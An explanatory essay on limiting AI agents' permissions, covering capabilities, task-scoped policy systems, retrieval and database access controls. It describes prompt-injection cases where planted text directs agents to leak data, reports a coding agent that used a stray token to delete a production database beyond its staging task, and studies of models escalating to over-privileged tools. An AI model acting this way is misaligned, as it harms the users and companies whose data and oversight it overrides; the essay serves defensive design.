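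The Model Context Protocol's rules also use "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, which can arise when a server connects agents to another company's service and uses one fixed identity for all of them. An attacker with a stolen authorisation code, a short-lived code that a program exchanges for an access token, could then obtain a token without the user's consent. The rules require such servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. This is a sensible repair, but a server that follows it may still be vulnerable to planted instructions.

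### Capabilities

Hardy's answer was to change the second premise, so that a request could not name an object without also carrying permission to use it. In Dana's program, by contrast, the identifier given to `read_document` is only a string, and the permission comes from the orchestrator's credential. This is ambient authority, which a program can use just by naming an object, because the authority comes from the program's surroundings and not from the request.

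A capability is an unforgeable permission for a particular object that also identifies that object. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for his output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there, even if he knew its name. The compiler would no longer have to choose between authorities, because each write would use the capability for that file.

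For Dana's question, `search_documents` could return 40 handles, each of which lets the program read one document. The orchestrator would keep the actual permissions in a table for that run, and the model would refer to a document only by its handle, such as "handle 7". If a planted sentence told the agent to open Dana's recruitment notes or send a message, the model could not do so, because the table would contain no handle for either. If Dana had asked the agent to send the result to her manager, the orchestrator could add a handle for that one recipient, and a planted sentence could not redirect the message. It could still make the model send the manager a false result, because a capability limits only what the program can act on.

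The main difficulty is deciding which handles to issue. If the search function returned a handle for anything the model searched for, a planted sentence could get at any of the 1,200 documents by prompting another search. The orchestrator would therefore have to choose the 40 documents before the model read any of them. The memo about a changed travel limit would not be among them, so the agent would have to stop and ask for it.

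Existing systems also limit how much handles can protect. Dana's document store uses names and access control lists, so a company that put handles in front of it would still need a broader credential inside the orchestrator, where an error could expose everything the credential covers. Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained, and he wanted capabilities to be the foundation. He also reported that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists and performed very well, though he was a senior architect at the company that built them. Rebuilding every data store a company uses would also be a much larger job than designing one operating system.

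Critics have also argued that capability systems cannot take back a permission once they have given it. Miller and Shapiro reply that these critics overlook the programs that people write to control access. For example, a company could give the agent access to a go-between program instead of the document itself, and switch the go-between off later. Dana's case is simpler because the orchestrator can delete the table of handles when the run ends.

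Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes capabilities for today's agents, arguing that agents will multiply the number of programs open to this kind of confusion. Semgrep is a security vendor. Its argument from Hardy's case is sound, but it doesn't resolve the difficult part, which is issuing the right permissions for a request as loosely worded as Dana's.

### An agent in a shared channel

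All of this assumes that the person who asks is the only one who reads the answer. Suppose instead that Dana asks her question in a chat channel, where the agent's answers are also visible to Ben, a contractor who is allowed to open only 9 of the 12 budget sheets. An OAuth token normally has one subject, so it can't represent the different rights of everyone in the channel.

With Dana's token, the agent reads all 12 sheets and might tell Ben that a team has overspent, even though he isn't allowed to see that team's budget. The store applies its permissions correctly, because the request came from Dana and she is allowed to read the sheets. A service account would be worse, since Ben could then ask the agent about those teams himself.

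The company could instead limit the agent to documents that every member may open. The answer would then be safe to post today, but the agent could check only nine teams and would have to say so, or Dana might think the list is complete. Each new member can shrink the set of documents the agent may use, and someone who joins next month may be able to scroll back to an answer based on documents they aren't allowed to open.

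Giving the channel's agent its own identity and access to a fixed set of documents is simpler. Anyone who joins the channel can then read those documents through the agent, so whoever manages the member list also manages access to the documents. That may be acceptable for a stable team, but it is a poor arrangement for a channel where anyone can invite a guest.

The best compromise is probably for the agent to read documents with the asker's token, send her the full answer privately, and post in the channel only what every member is allowed to know. The orchestrator would need to check the permissions of everyone who will read the answer, not just the asker's, and a token for reading documents doesn't do that.

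The agent may also use Dana's rights to do what Ben asks, if it reads the channel while it holds her token and he writes "include the marketing team's full budget". Ben is then in the position of Tymshare's customer. He doesn't need to plant a document, and he may not mean any harm. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by starting a separate run for each person's request, with only that person's token, and by keeping results obtained with one person's rights out of another's run. However, the agent will then follow a group conversation less well.

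### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both published accounts that agree on the main events but differ on what happened to the backups.

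heise online's *AI agent deletes data* retells the account that PocketOS founder Jer Crane gave in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required a token, which the agent found elsewhere in the company's data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but its permissions also allowed the agent to delete production data.

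Crane wrote that the agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds with a single call, and that Railway's system required no confirmation. He said Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the call deleted those too, and his newest usable backup was three months old. When he asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had violated. Crane called this a confession, but the model generated the list after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The list does suggest that written rules alone did not restrain the agent.

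Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API accepted the call as it would have accepted one from any authorised script, and deleted the volume immediately, whereas a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

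The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. Railway also had tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes Railway's post as an apparent admission of some blame.

Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Railway has since recovered the database, and he says the customer has all its data back. A copy therefore survived somewhere, but Crane may not have been able to reach it without Railway's help. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked whether the company could restore a volume lost on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that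 deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

The case is an example of ambient authority. The agent's task concerned the staging environment, and nobody had given it permission to delete production data. It got that authority from a token in a file that happened to be on the machine, and with the token it only had to name a volume to delete it. The agent was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it acted on its own initiative, and neither account mentions anyone with less authority leading it to do this.

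Railway would have refused the call if the agent had used a short-lived token limited to staging and had no access to the broader one. Issuing better tokens therefore doesn't help much until a company also removes the old ones. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules leave some of this problem in place, because MCP servers that run locally and communicate with the agent over standard input and output are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, where other software on the same machine may be able to find them.

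Railway recommends that agents connect through its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and lets the user choose which projects to expose. An agent can still misuse a permitted function on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's predefined functions make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

Railway also changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as on the website, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane could have reversed the agent's call under these rules, but the agent could still have used the same token for anything else the account allowed.

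## Limiting permissions to the task

A token limited to the staging environment would have protected PocketOS's production data. A company can limit permissions for every request in this way, but the right limit changes from one request to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. A classic access token with the broad `repo` scope lets the assistant use about 40 functions, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. To summarise the open issues of one project, the assistant needs only two read-only functions in that project. A token limited to those functions would no longer be enough if the user then asked the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

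*Beyond OAuth* points out that OAuth scopes don't cover the arguments that a task implies, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. A company that wants to limit those arguments has to do so somewhere else, usually in the orchestrator.

### Five levels of narrowing

The coarsest level is the list of functions that the orchestrator shows the model. For Dana's question, the orchestrator can leave `send_message` off the list. It should also refuse any call to that function, because models sometimes call functions that aren't on their list.

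The orchestrator can decide at each step which of the functions left on the list the agent may call. It might allow `read_document` only after the search has returned, and withdraw every function once the agent starts writing its answer. It can also restrict the arguments, so that `query_expenses` accepts only the third quarter, and limit the data a function returns. An expense line may include the traveller's name and hotel, but Dana's program adds up only the amounts, so the orchestrator can remove the other fields before the program receives them.

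The remaining level concerns sub-agents, which another agent starts to do part of its job. Dana's agent might start one to read the budget sheets. If the sub-agent inherits all of its parent's permissions, an attacker who plants a sentence in one sheet can misuse all of them. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-formed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from agent to sub-agent.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents with a system called CapScope. CapScope sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or function results. When the agent later starts a sub-agent, it specifies the sub-agent's role, subtask and requested permissions in the same call, and CapScope removes any permissions that exceed the maximum. Sub-agents that run inside the parent's process need a separate record of their permissions.

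### A policy for Dana's request

A small policy for Dana's question could look like this:

```text
default: block

search_documents(query)         allow; return only entries in TRAVEL_Q3
read_document(id)               allow if id is in TRAVEL_Q3
query_expenses(team, quarter)   allow if team is in TEAMS and quarter = "Q3";
                                return only the amounts
sub-agents                      read_document only, on the same condition
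```

`TRAVEL_Q3` is a list of the 40 travel documents, which the orchestrator takes from the store's filing labels before the model reads anything. `TEAMS` lists the company's twelve teams. The orchestrator checks every call against these rules:

```text
query_expenses(team="Marketing", quarter="Q3")    passes
query_expenses(team="Marketing", quarter="Q2")    fails
```

Both calls name a permitted function, and the finance database might accept both with Dana's token. The orchestrator blocks the second because its quarter doesn't match the rule. It also blocks every call to `send_message`, which has no rule. The rules cover calls from a generated program too, unless the program can reach the data another way.

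The policy also stops the agent from reading the August memo about a changed travel limit, so the orchestrator should include the reason for the refusal in its error message and let the agent ask Dana for access.

### Four ways to make the policy

In the simplest policy, an administrator sets fixed permissions for each role. Every finance analyst's agent, for example, gets the same functions, whatever the analyst asks. This avoids relying on a model to set the limits, but the limits have to be wide enough for everything an analyst might ask for, and permissions this broad tend to go unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one security vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions.

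#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines policies as rules over function names and arguments, much like the one for Dana. It blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's task and proposes updates as results arrive.

In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes allowing three more functions. Before the change takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks whether the new policy allows more calls than the old one. It does, so somebody has to approve it. When the agent later finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes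 restricting messages to that name. Progent applies this change automatically because it narrows the policy.

One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows it and adds `send_email` to the policy, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls open to the agent can shrink but cannot grow without approval.

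The guarantee depends on how well the approver screens requests for more functions. Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both arrive in emails and both lead to such a request, and the solver cannot distinguish the honest one from the malicious one. Progent can send these requests to a person, deny them all or approve them all, but approving them all lets the attacker's request through. On AgentDojo, a test suite that plants instructions in agents' data, only 6 percent of policy updates needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them with some care.

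Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, report that it cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another test suite, ASB, without making the agents less useful. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that makes the agent send a false summary to the right person.

#### MiniScope

Another system, MiniScope, computes permissions from OAuth scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) describes how MiniScope works out which scopes contain which others across ten applications. It then solves an optimisation problem to find a minimal set of scopes that is sufficient for the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve that set. The company does not have to write rules by hand, but the permissions can be no narrower than the scopes the vendor offers.

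#### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and context the developers have marked as trusted, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. It isn't given the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't change the policy. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy.

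In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows sending only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deletion. The model writes a reason for each rule so that people can review the rules. In this example, the reason given for the recipient rule is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such mismatches.

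Conseca's developers tested a prototype on 20 office tasks they had written. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca. With a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2, but it also obeyed a planted email asking it to forward security reports. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails.

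That exception shows a limit of the whole approach. The policy model can't read the emails, so it can't predict which actions they will require. A policy written beforehand must therefore either block the work or allow broad categories of actions. Sequences of actions are another weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent under an attacker's influence could predict Conseca's policies and propose actions that each look harmless but together achieve the attacker's goal.

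### When the task description is false

Dana typed her question herself, but a task description often contains text from other people. She might paste in a supplier's email, or another agent might write the task after reading a document. An attacker who controls part of the description can ask for extra permissions before any check on later changes begins.

| How the policy is made | What the company must trust | Effect of a tampered description |
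|---|---|---|
| Fixed by role | The administrators who define the roles | None, since the role doesn't depend on the task |
| Progent | The model that drafts the first policy, and whoever approves expansions | The first policy may already be too broad |
| MiniScope | The vendor's list of scopes, the agent's plan and the user's judgement | The agent may plan for the attacker's task, and the user has to notice |
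| Conseca | The user's request, the context marked as trusted and the model that writes the policy | The policy may allow the attacker's actions |

Progent's solver doesn't help here, because it compares each policy with the one before, and there is no earlier policy to compare with the first. CapScope's early ceiling has the same gap, because it protects against text the agent reads later but not text already in the task.

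A company can reduce the risk by basing the policy only on the words Dana typed and treating anything she pasted as data. It should also set a limit on permissions that no task description can widen. If Dana's role never allows an agent to send documents outside the company, an agent given a false description can at worst get the role's other permissions.

### Combinations and mandatory access control

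Permissions that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses this risk, because agents can pass work to each other through shared files or messages. Suppose one sub-agent may read a company's budget sheets and write to a shared folder, while another may read that folder and email suppliers. Each has fewer permissions than its parent agent, but together they can email the budgets to suppliers. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others before a company deploys them. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

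Parkinson and colleagues suggest forbidding certain combinations within a session. One of their rules forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can send data out or change something. Each extra permission uses up part of the agent's permission budget, and the amount used is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties that the session would then have. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would complete the set. If Dana's agent has read a supplier's document and a confidential budget sheet, it can't obtain `send_message` for the rest of the session, even if it gives up its permission to read, because the text is still in its context. Sub-agents inherit the properties for the same reason. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

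Operating systems have long enforced rules like these through mandatory access control, in which the organisation sets the rules centrally and ordinary users and programs can't override them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, adapted this method to agents in a system called SEAgent. They label each function by what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how much damage it can do, whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. They also label agents and document databases. As the agent works, SEAgent records the flow of information in a graph and checks it against the rules. One rule blocks a damaging write if information from an external, unfiltered source led to it. Another blocks the agent from sending email after it has used a function that returns personal, highly sensitive data.

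The researchers report that none of the attacks they tested succeeded against SEAgent, and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. This result depends on the labels, which a language model produced and people then checked. In Dana's case, an administrator might well label the company's document store as internal and trusted, even though a supplier wrote one of the travel documents. The rule about external sources would then not apply. The rule about personal data might not apply either, since budget sheets aren't obviously personal.

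SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks it. SEAgent's users can permanently exempt a pattern by choosing to always allow it, which makes the system less mandatory than its name suggests. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to, but the AuthorizationBench results contradict this.

### Noyan's experiment

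The best available measurement of how much task-level limits add to role-based permissions comes from an experiment by one independent researcher. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs, out of 15. He trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict each task's permissions from its description, and tested it on the other 100.

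Noyan weighted the permissions by risk:

| Risk | Permissions | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Low | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 15 | | 31 |

An agent with every permission therefore has an exposure of 31. Limiting each agent to its department's role reduced exposure by 8.65 points on average, or 27.9 percent. Adding the task classifier increased the reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4 percent. The classifier alone reduced exposure by 84.2 percent, so combining it with the roles made almost no difference.

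The measure counts every removed permission as a gain, even if the task needed it, so a system that denied everything would score 100 percent. The extra 0.2 points from the roles came entirely from two tasks in which the role limit removed a permission the task required. The permissions left after the classifier ran are more informative. They were worth 4.89 points for an average task, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary.

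However, the classifier denied at least one needed permission in 21 percent of tasks, and in 23 percent with the role limits added. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that deployment would require wrong denials in under 10 percent of tasks and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true value of the 21 percent rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 30 percent, but that whole range is above his limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model that he tested for comparison, wrongly denied permissions in as few as 10 percent of tasks, but only by granting many that the tasks didn't need. An analyst whose agent fails or stops for permission on one in five questions will probably ask for broader permissions.

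Noyan also tried rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending external email. When the classifier was working, these rules never removed anything. When he bypassed it, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. A rule that applies only when an agent has used one permission and then tries to use the other would avoid most of this blocking, though Noyan hasn't tested one.

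The experiment used only synthetic, legitimate tasks, so it doesn't measure how the classifier behaves under attack. Noyan expects it to grant too much when someone has poisoned the task description. The 15 permissions are also coarse. One of them, `database_read`, covers every table and accounted for 34 percent of the weighted risk from unnecessary grants. For Dana's question, such a classifier could remove `send_message` but couldn't separate the 40 travel documents from the other 9,960. The experiment supports limiting which functions an agent can call for a given task, but it didn't test limits on the arguments to those functions.

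### Whether a task has one smallest permission set

Least privilege seems to rest on the assumption that each task has one smallest set of permissions. Xu tested this assumption on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. A grant is a set of scopes, and it is sufficient if it authorises every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another if the other authorises all the same operations and more. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller.

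A task can have two minimal grants, neither smaller than the other, which Xu calls incomparable. For example, an agent can read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two scopes. The first covers 286 operations in 10 services, and 144 of those operations change data. The second covers 565 operations in 27 services, but only 61 of those operations change data. A company might choose the first if it worries more about leaks, or the second if it worries more about damage.

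Between 29.8 and 33.3 percent of the Microsoft tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on the type of authorisation. The figure was 3.2 percent for tasks built from Google's resources, probably because Google's scopes are finer. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates describe the catalogues, not employees' requests.

Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't settle the choice, because both permissions in an incomparable pair have the same rating. This was true of 67.4 and 74.4 percent of such pairs in the two main types of authorisation. For example, either of two permissions is enough to list and create OAuth permission grants. Both have the top rating, but one allows 355 operations and the other 11. A system that computes a single minimal set will choose between them by a rule the user never sees. Xu recommends showing the alternatives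 to whoever approves the grant.

The problem comes mostly from the scopes vendors offer. When two grants each cover the task but neither contains the other, the operations they share also cover the task, so the vendor could offer a scope with only those operations. A company doesn't have to wait for this, because its orchestrator can hold the broader token and allow only the calls the task needs, as Dana's policy does. The choice of scope still matters, however, because the orchestrator's rules don't restrict someone who steals the token.

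Xu also told six leading models to choose the grant with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1 percent, though, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. The models were less reliable at weighing minimal grants against each other than at following the instruction to pick one.

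### Which function a model chooses unprompted

An agent may also choose a more powerful function than it needs from those its policy allows. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios to measure this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario has six functions that can each complete the task, three with lower privileges and three with higher. A lower-privilege function may at first return a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted a failure when an agent used a higher-privilege function before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

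Six of eleven models failed in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest failure rate at 64.9 percent, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10 percent. All of these models now have successors. Errors had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege function in only 5 scenarios, but it escalated in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege function and in 35 after trying two. The failure rates therefore mainly reflect how agents behave after repeated errors.

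A follow-up experiment supports this reading. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models. When nothing failed, two small Qwen models used a higher-privilege function in only 8.1 and 6.1 percent of scenarios. The study didn't test the larger models in this condition. Some of the rerun's rates also differed from the original ones, most of all for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate fell from 55.9 to 12.9 percent. That model often responded to an error by calling a function that didn't exist.

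Their main question was whether it helps to show a model how powerful each function is. They added a label to each description, with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. The largest improvement from labels alone was in Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a higher-privilege function too early | Finished without one |
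|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful functions, but mostly delayed that use rather than preventing it. In one scenario, the model with labels tried each lower-privilege function once, got three errors and then used the same powerful function as before. When also given the instruction, it retried the first function, which worked. Part of the instruction's advantage probably comes from its advice to retry, which was the right move in every scenario.

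Labels about response time, added as a control, didn't reduce early use in any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege and not merely from the extra text. In a smaller test on two local models, most of the benefit remained when 30 percent of the privilege labels were random. That test covered careless labelling but not deliberate deception. A dishonest provider could label its most powerful function as low-privilege, so a company should write the labels itself and still block the calls that Dana's task doesn't need.

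## Access control inside document stores and databases

The policy for Dana's request allows `read_document` for 40 identifiers, but it doesn't establish whether she may still open those documents. The documents or rows a function may touch depend on rules separate from the permission to call it, and those rules change whenever someone edits an access control list or moves to another team. The store holds those rules, so it has to apply them at each call. It is also the only place that every route to the data passes through, whereas the orchestrator's rules on functions and arguments don't apply to a reporting tool or a second agent.

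The model shouldn't be able to specify which user is making a request. If `query_expenses` took the user's name as an argument, an instruction planted in text the model reads could make it enter the finance director's name. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) examines this problem in a property-management database whose customers, called tenants, share the same tables. Its design removes the tenant argument from the functions, so the credential alone determines whose data the agent can reach.

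### Searching only what Dana may open

Many document searches compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. `search_documents` computes an embedding of the query and returns the passages closest to it. This calculation does not depend on who may read a passage. In tests reported by *Securing the Agent* (2026), search without a permission check returned other tenants' data in 98 to 100 percent of probes. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested searches of agents' stored notes and found forbidden items in 82 percent of the 100,000 contexts that an unrestricted search assembled.

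The usual remedy is to copy each document's access control list into the search index, next to its embeddings. The system can then use the lists to filter documents before or after the similarity search.

Suppose the search applies permissions after it retrieves documents. It fetches the 20 closest documents out of 10,000, then removes those that Dana may not open. She may open 12 percent of the store, so if permissions were unrelated to relevance, only two or three of the 20 would remain. The search would have to fetch about 167 to leave her with 20. Her travel question would return more, because she may open all 40 relevant documents, but a question about pay might return nothing. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes this shortage as a known weakness of filtering after the search.

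If the search applies the lists first, it considers only Dana's 1,200 documents. The *Audience-Bound* tests measured recall as the share of relevant, permitted items that appeared in the first five results. Applying the lists first raised recall by 0.298 compared with unrestricted search, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places. It did no better than filtering afterwards, but the test had too few distracting items to leave that method short of results.

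Two measurements of whether late filtering leaks appear to conflict, most likely because they measured exposure at different points. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a measurement in which fetching first and checking permissions later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries. In the *Audience-Bound* tests, the late filter let no unauthorised text reach the model. A late filter removes a passage only after it has left the index, and any software that handles the passage in between may have copied it into a log.

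A filter that never returns a forbidden passage can still reveal something about it. Many search engines give rare words more weight and count rarity across all documents, so the scores of a user's own documents can shift with the contents of documents the user can't open. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attacks on two systems that filter after the search and concludes that the design is "inherently brittle" when users can send rich queries. The attacks work best for someone who can send the database any query. The paper does not establish whether they would work through an application that offers only a few fixed queries.

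Separate indexes for each group of users close this channel, but a document that several groups may read must then be stored in each group's index. *HONEYBEE* (2025) compromises by dividing the documents into partitions based on the company's roles. Its searches ran up to six times faster than filtered searches on one shared index, and it used 1.4 times as much storage.

The filter can run in the application's code or in the database engine. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared the two and found that a bug in the application's filter caused leaks in 2 of 1,000 queries, while the engine's filter had none. That is too small a difference to prove much. The better argument for the engine is that it applies the filter even when a programmer writes a new search function and forgets to include one.

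Both filters depend on the accuracy of the lists they read. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some defences leaked again when researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10 percent of the documents' labels.

### Copies that outlive a permission

Copied access lists go out of date. Suppose Dana leaves a project at noon and the index copies the access lists at midnight. For twelve hours, her searches still return titles and extracts from the project's documents. If `read_document` opens a document in the store with her token, the store checks the current list and denies access. The orchestrator can make the same check on search results before it passes any title or extract to the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes such a defence, which rechecks permissions just before retrieved content enters the model. This check requires an extra lookup for every result.

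Keeping documents, access lists and embeddings in one database avoids much of the copying. *Beyond Similarity Search* counted about 1,800 lines of synchronisation code with seven failure modes in a system of three separate services, compared with 120 lines and no such failure modes in a single database. The paper argues for the single database, so its count may favour that design, but it is plausible that a single database needs less synchronisation code and has fewer ways to fail.

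Checking permissions at the source works only for content that still corresponds to a document there. Suppose Dana's agent saves a summary of twelve budget sheets to avoid rereading them, and the company later withdraws her access to three of the sheets. The store will refuse her those three, but the summary is a new text with no access list of its own, so the agent can keep using it to answer her questions.

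A safe rule is to record which documents went into each summary and to use the summary only for people who may currently open all of them. Under this rule, Dana loses the whole summary, including the information about the nine teams she may still see, until the agent writes a new one. The *Audience-Bound* system likewise ties each stored item to the people who may receive it. Its two versions assembled 200,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item. The design guarantees this if the recorded permissions are correct and current.

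Embeddings can also remain after a permission ends, and they are easier to overlook. Deleting a document from the store doesn't delete its embeddings from a separate index. Companies also often send documents to a cloud service to compute the embeddings. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) points out that this puts the data partly outside its owner's control before any model has answered a question. The paper proposes anonymising documents before indexing them. That may suit medical notes, but if it removed the team names from Dana's budget sheets, the agent couldn't answer her question.

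### Files that were shared too widely

The agent can show Dana something she shouldn't see even when every control works. Suppose a manager saved a salary review years ago in a folder that the whole company can open. The review is then one of Dana's 1,200 permitted documents, although nobody intended that. It caused no trouble while nobody knew it was there, but a search by meaning will find it the first time someone asks about pay, and the filter and the check at the source will both let it through.

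The company can distinguish this from a broken control by having Dana open the file without the agent. If Dana can't open it, the fault is in the agent's route to the file, such as a stale list or an overly broad service account. If Dana can, the sharing settings are wrong, and fixing the agent won't help. Someone has to find the folders that are open to everyone and restrict access to them, starting with the sensitive ones. Removing a folder from the index in the meantime makes its files harder to find, but anyone with the link can still open them.

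### One query under three database controls

Unlike documents, database rows usually don't have their own access lists. The answer to a query may also combine thousands of rows and not exist until the query runs. As long as `query_expenses` accepts only a team and a quarter, the company's programmers control the query behind it. But many companies want their analysts to ask a wider range of questions, so they let a model write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines this task as turning a question and a description of the database's tables into a query whose result answers the question.

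For Dana's question, the model might write this:

```sql
SELECT employee, team, amount
FROM expenses
WHERE quarter = 'Q3';
```

The query returns every expense line with the employee's name, but she needs only a total for each team.

#### A read-only role

The simplest control is a database role that can read certain tables and change nothing:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON expenses TO analysts;
```

If the agent's login has only this role, the generated query runs and returns all the names. The database would refuse a command to delete the table or a query on the salaries table. The role therefore prevents the kind of damage PocketOS suffered, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading more than it needs from a permitted table.

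A read-only role also needs a time limit, because a query that only reads can still overload the server. In an experiment in *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent combined every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for 30 minutes.

#### A view

A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. The company could define one that contains only team totals, and give the role access to the view but not to the table:

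```sql
CREATE VIEW team_travel AS
  SELECT team, quarter, SUM(amount) AS spent
  FROM expenses
  WHERE category = 'travel'
  GROUP BY team, quarter;

REVOKE SELECT ON expenses FROM analysts;
GRANT SELECT ON team_travel TO analysts;
```

The generated query now fails with a permission error. The model can read the error and query the `team_travel` view instead, which returns twelve totals and no names. This is almost exactly what Dana asked for, but only because someone anticipated her question. If she next asks how much of the spending went on hotels, an administrator has to write another view.

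#### Row-level security

Row-level security attaches a condition to the table itself, and the database adds it to every query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the company could restore the role's access to the table and write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE expenses ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY by_team ON expenses FOR SELECT
  USING (team IN (SELECT team FROM team_access
                  WHERE person = current_user));
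```

The table `team_access` lists which teams' expenses each person may see. Dana may see all twelve, so the generated query returns the same lines as before. When Ben, the contractor, asks the question, the same query returns only the lines for the nine teams he may see.

Ben gets no error, and the model may tell him it has checked the whole company. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) mentions that this kind of silent suppression is hard to debug. The orchestrator could compare the teams in the result with the full list of team names and tell Ben that three are missing, if he is allowed to know they exist.

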